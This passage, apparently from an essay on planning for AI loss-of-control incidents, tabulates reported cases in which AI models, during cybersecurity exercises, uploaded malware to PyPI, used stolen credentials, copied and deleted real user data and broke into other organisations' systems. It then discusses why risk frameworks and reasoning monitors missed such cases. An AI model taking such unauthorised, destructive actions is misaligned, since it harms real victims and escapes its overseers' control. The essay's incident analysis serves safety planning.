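| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. It then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed the software to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
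| An unreleased research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts | Concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems | Had tried and failed to abandon the task |

Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate these incidents in its pre-release tests. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

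Some scenario sets are confidential, so it is hard to prove that nobody had written such a scenario. Several published frameworks have a category that could include it, such as the MIT study's "dangerous capabilities", but a planner would have learned little from the category. SaferAI's list of attackers has no place for an AI model. In the library by Mengesha and colleagues, which appeared after the first disclosures, the incidents would count as loss of control with tangible harm and no self-improvement. None of the three factors for that class distinguishes a model that is trying to escape from one that treats its situation as a game.

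Gruetzemacher's division between adversarial and accidental loss of control also fits the 2026 incidents poorly. The models attacked on purpose, but Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or were trying to evade oversight. The framework would exclude these incidents anyway, because it covers only catastrophes. Stix and colleagues include smaller events. They divide loss of control into deviation, which does limited harm; bounded loss of control, which does great damage but can be contained; and strict loss of control, which ends in human extinction. The 2026 incidents probably count as deviation, so a planner who always picks the most severe scenario in a category would have passed over the kind that happened.

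The incidents also change which measures look useful. The attacks lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The one by Claude Opus 4.6 took place in January, but Anthropic identified it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed it. A legal power to shut the model down would have been useless because nobody knew about the attack. A way to warn the victims and help them repair the damage would have been more useful. Plans also cannot rely on the developer's alarms. Anthropic found that one new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. However, Anthropic's new live monitors did catch such behaviour reliably.

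Responders should also be cautious about early explanations. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. If a plan had required officials to choose between accident and misbehaviour on the first day, they would have chosen wrongly.

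Anthropic has since added a similar misconfigured exercise to its tests. That is sensible, but scenario writers who stop there would be planning only for an incident that has already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Planners could instead treat the cause as two factors: whether the model thinks its target is real, and whether it has internet access by mistake or by permission. The 2026 incidents already cover three of the four combinations.
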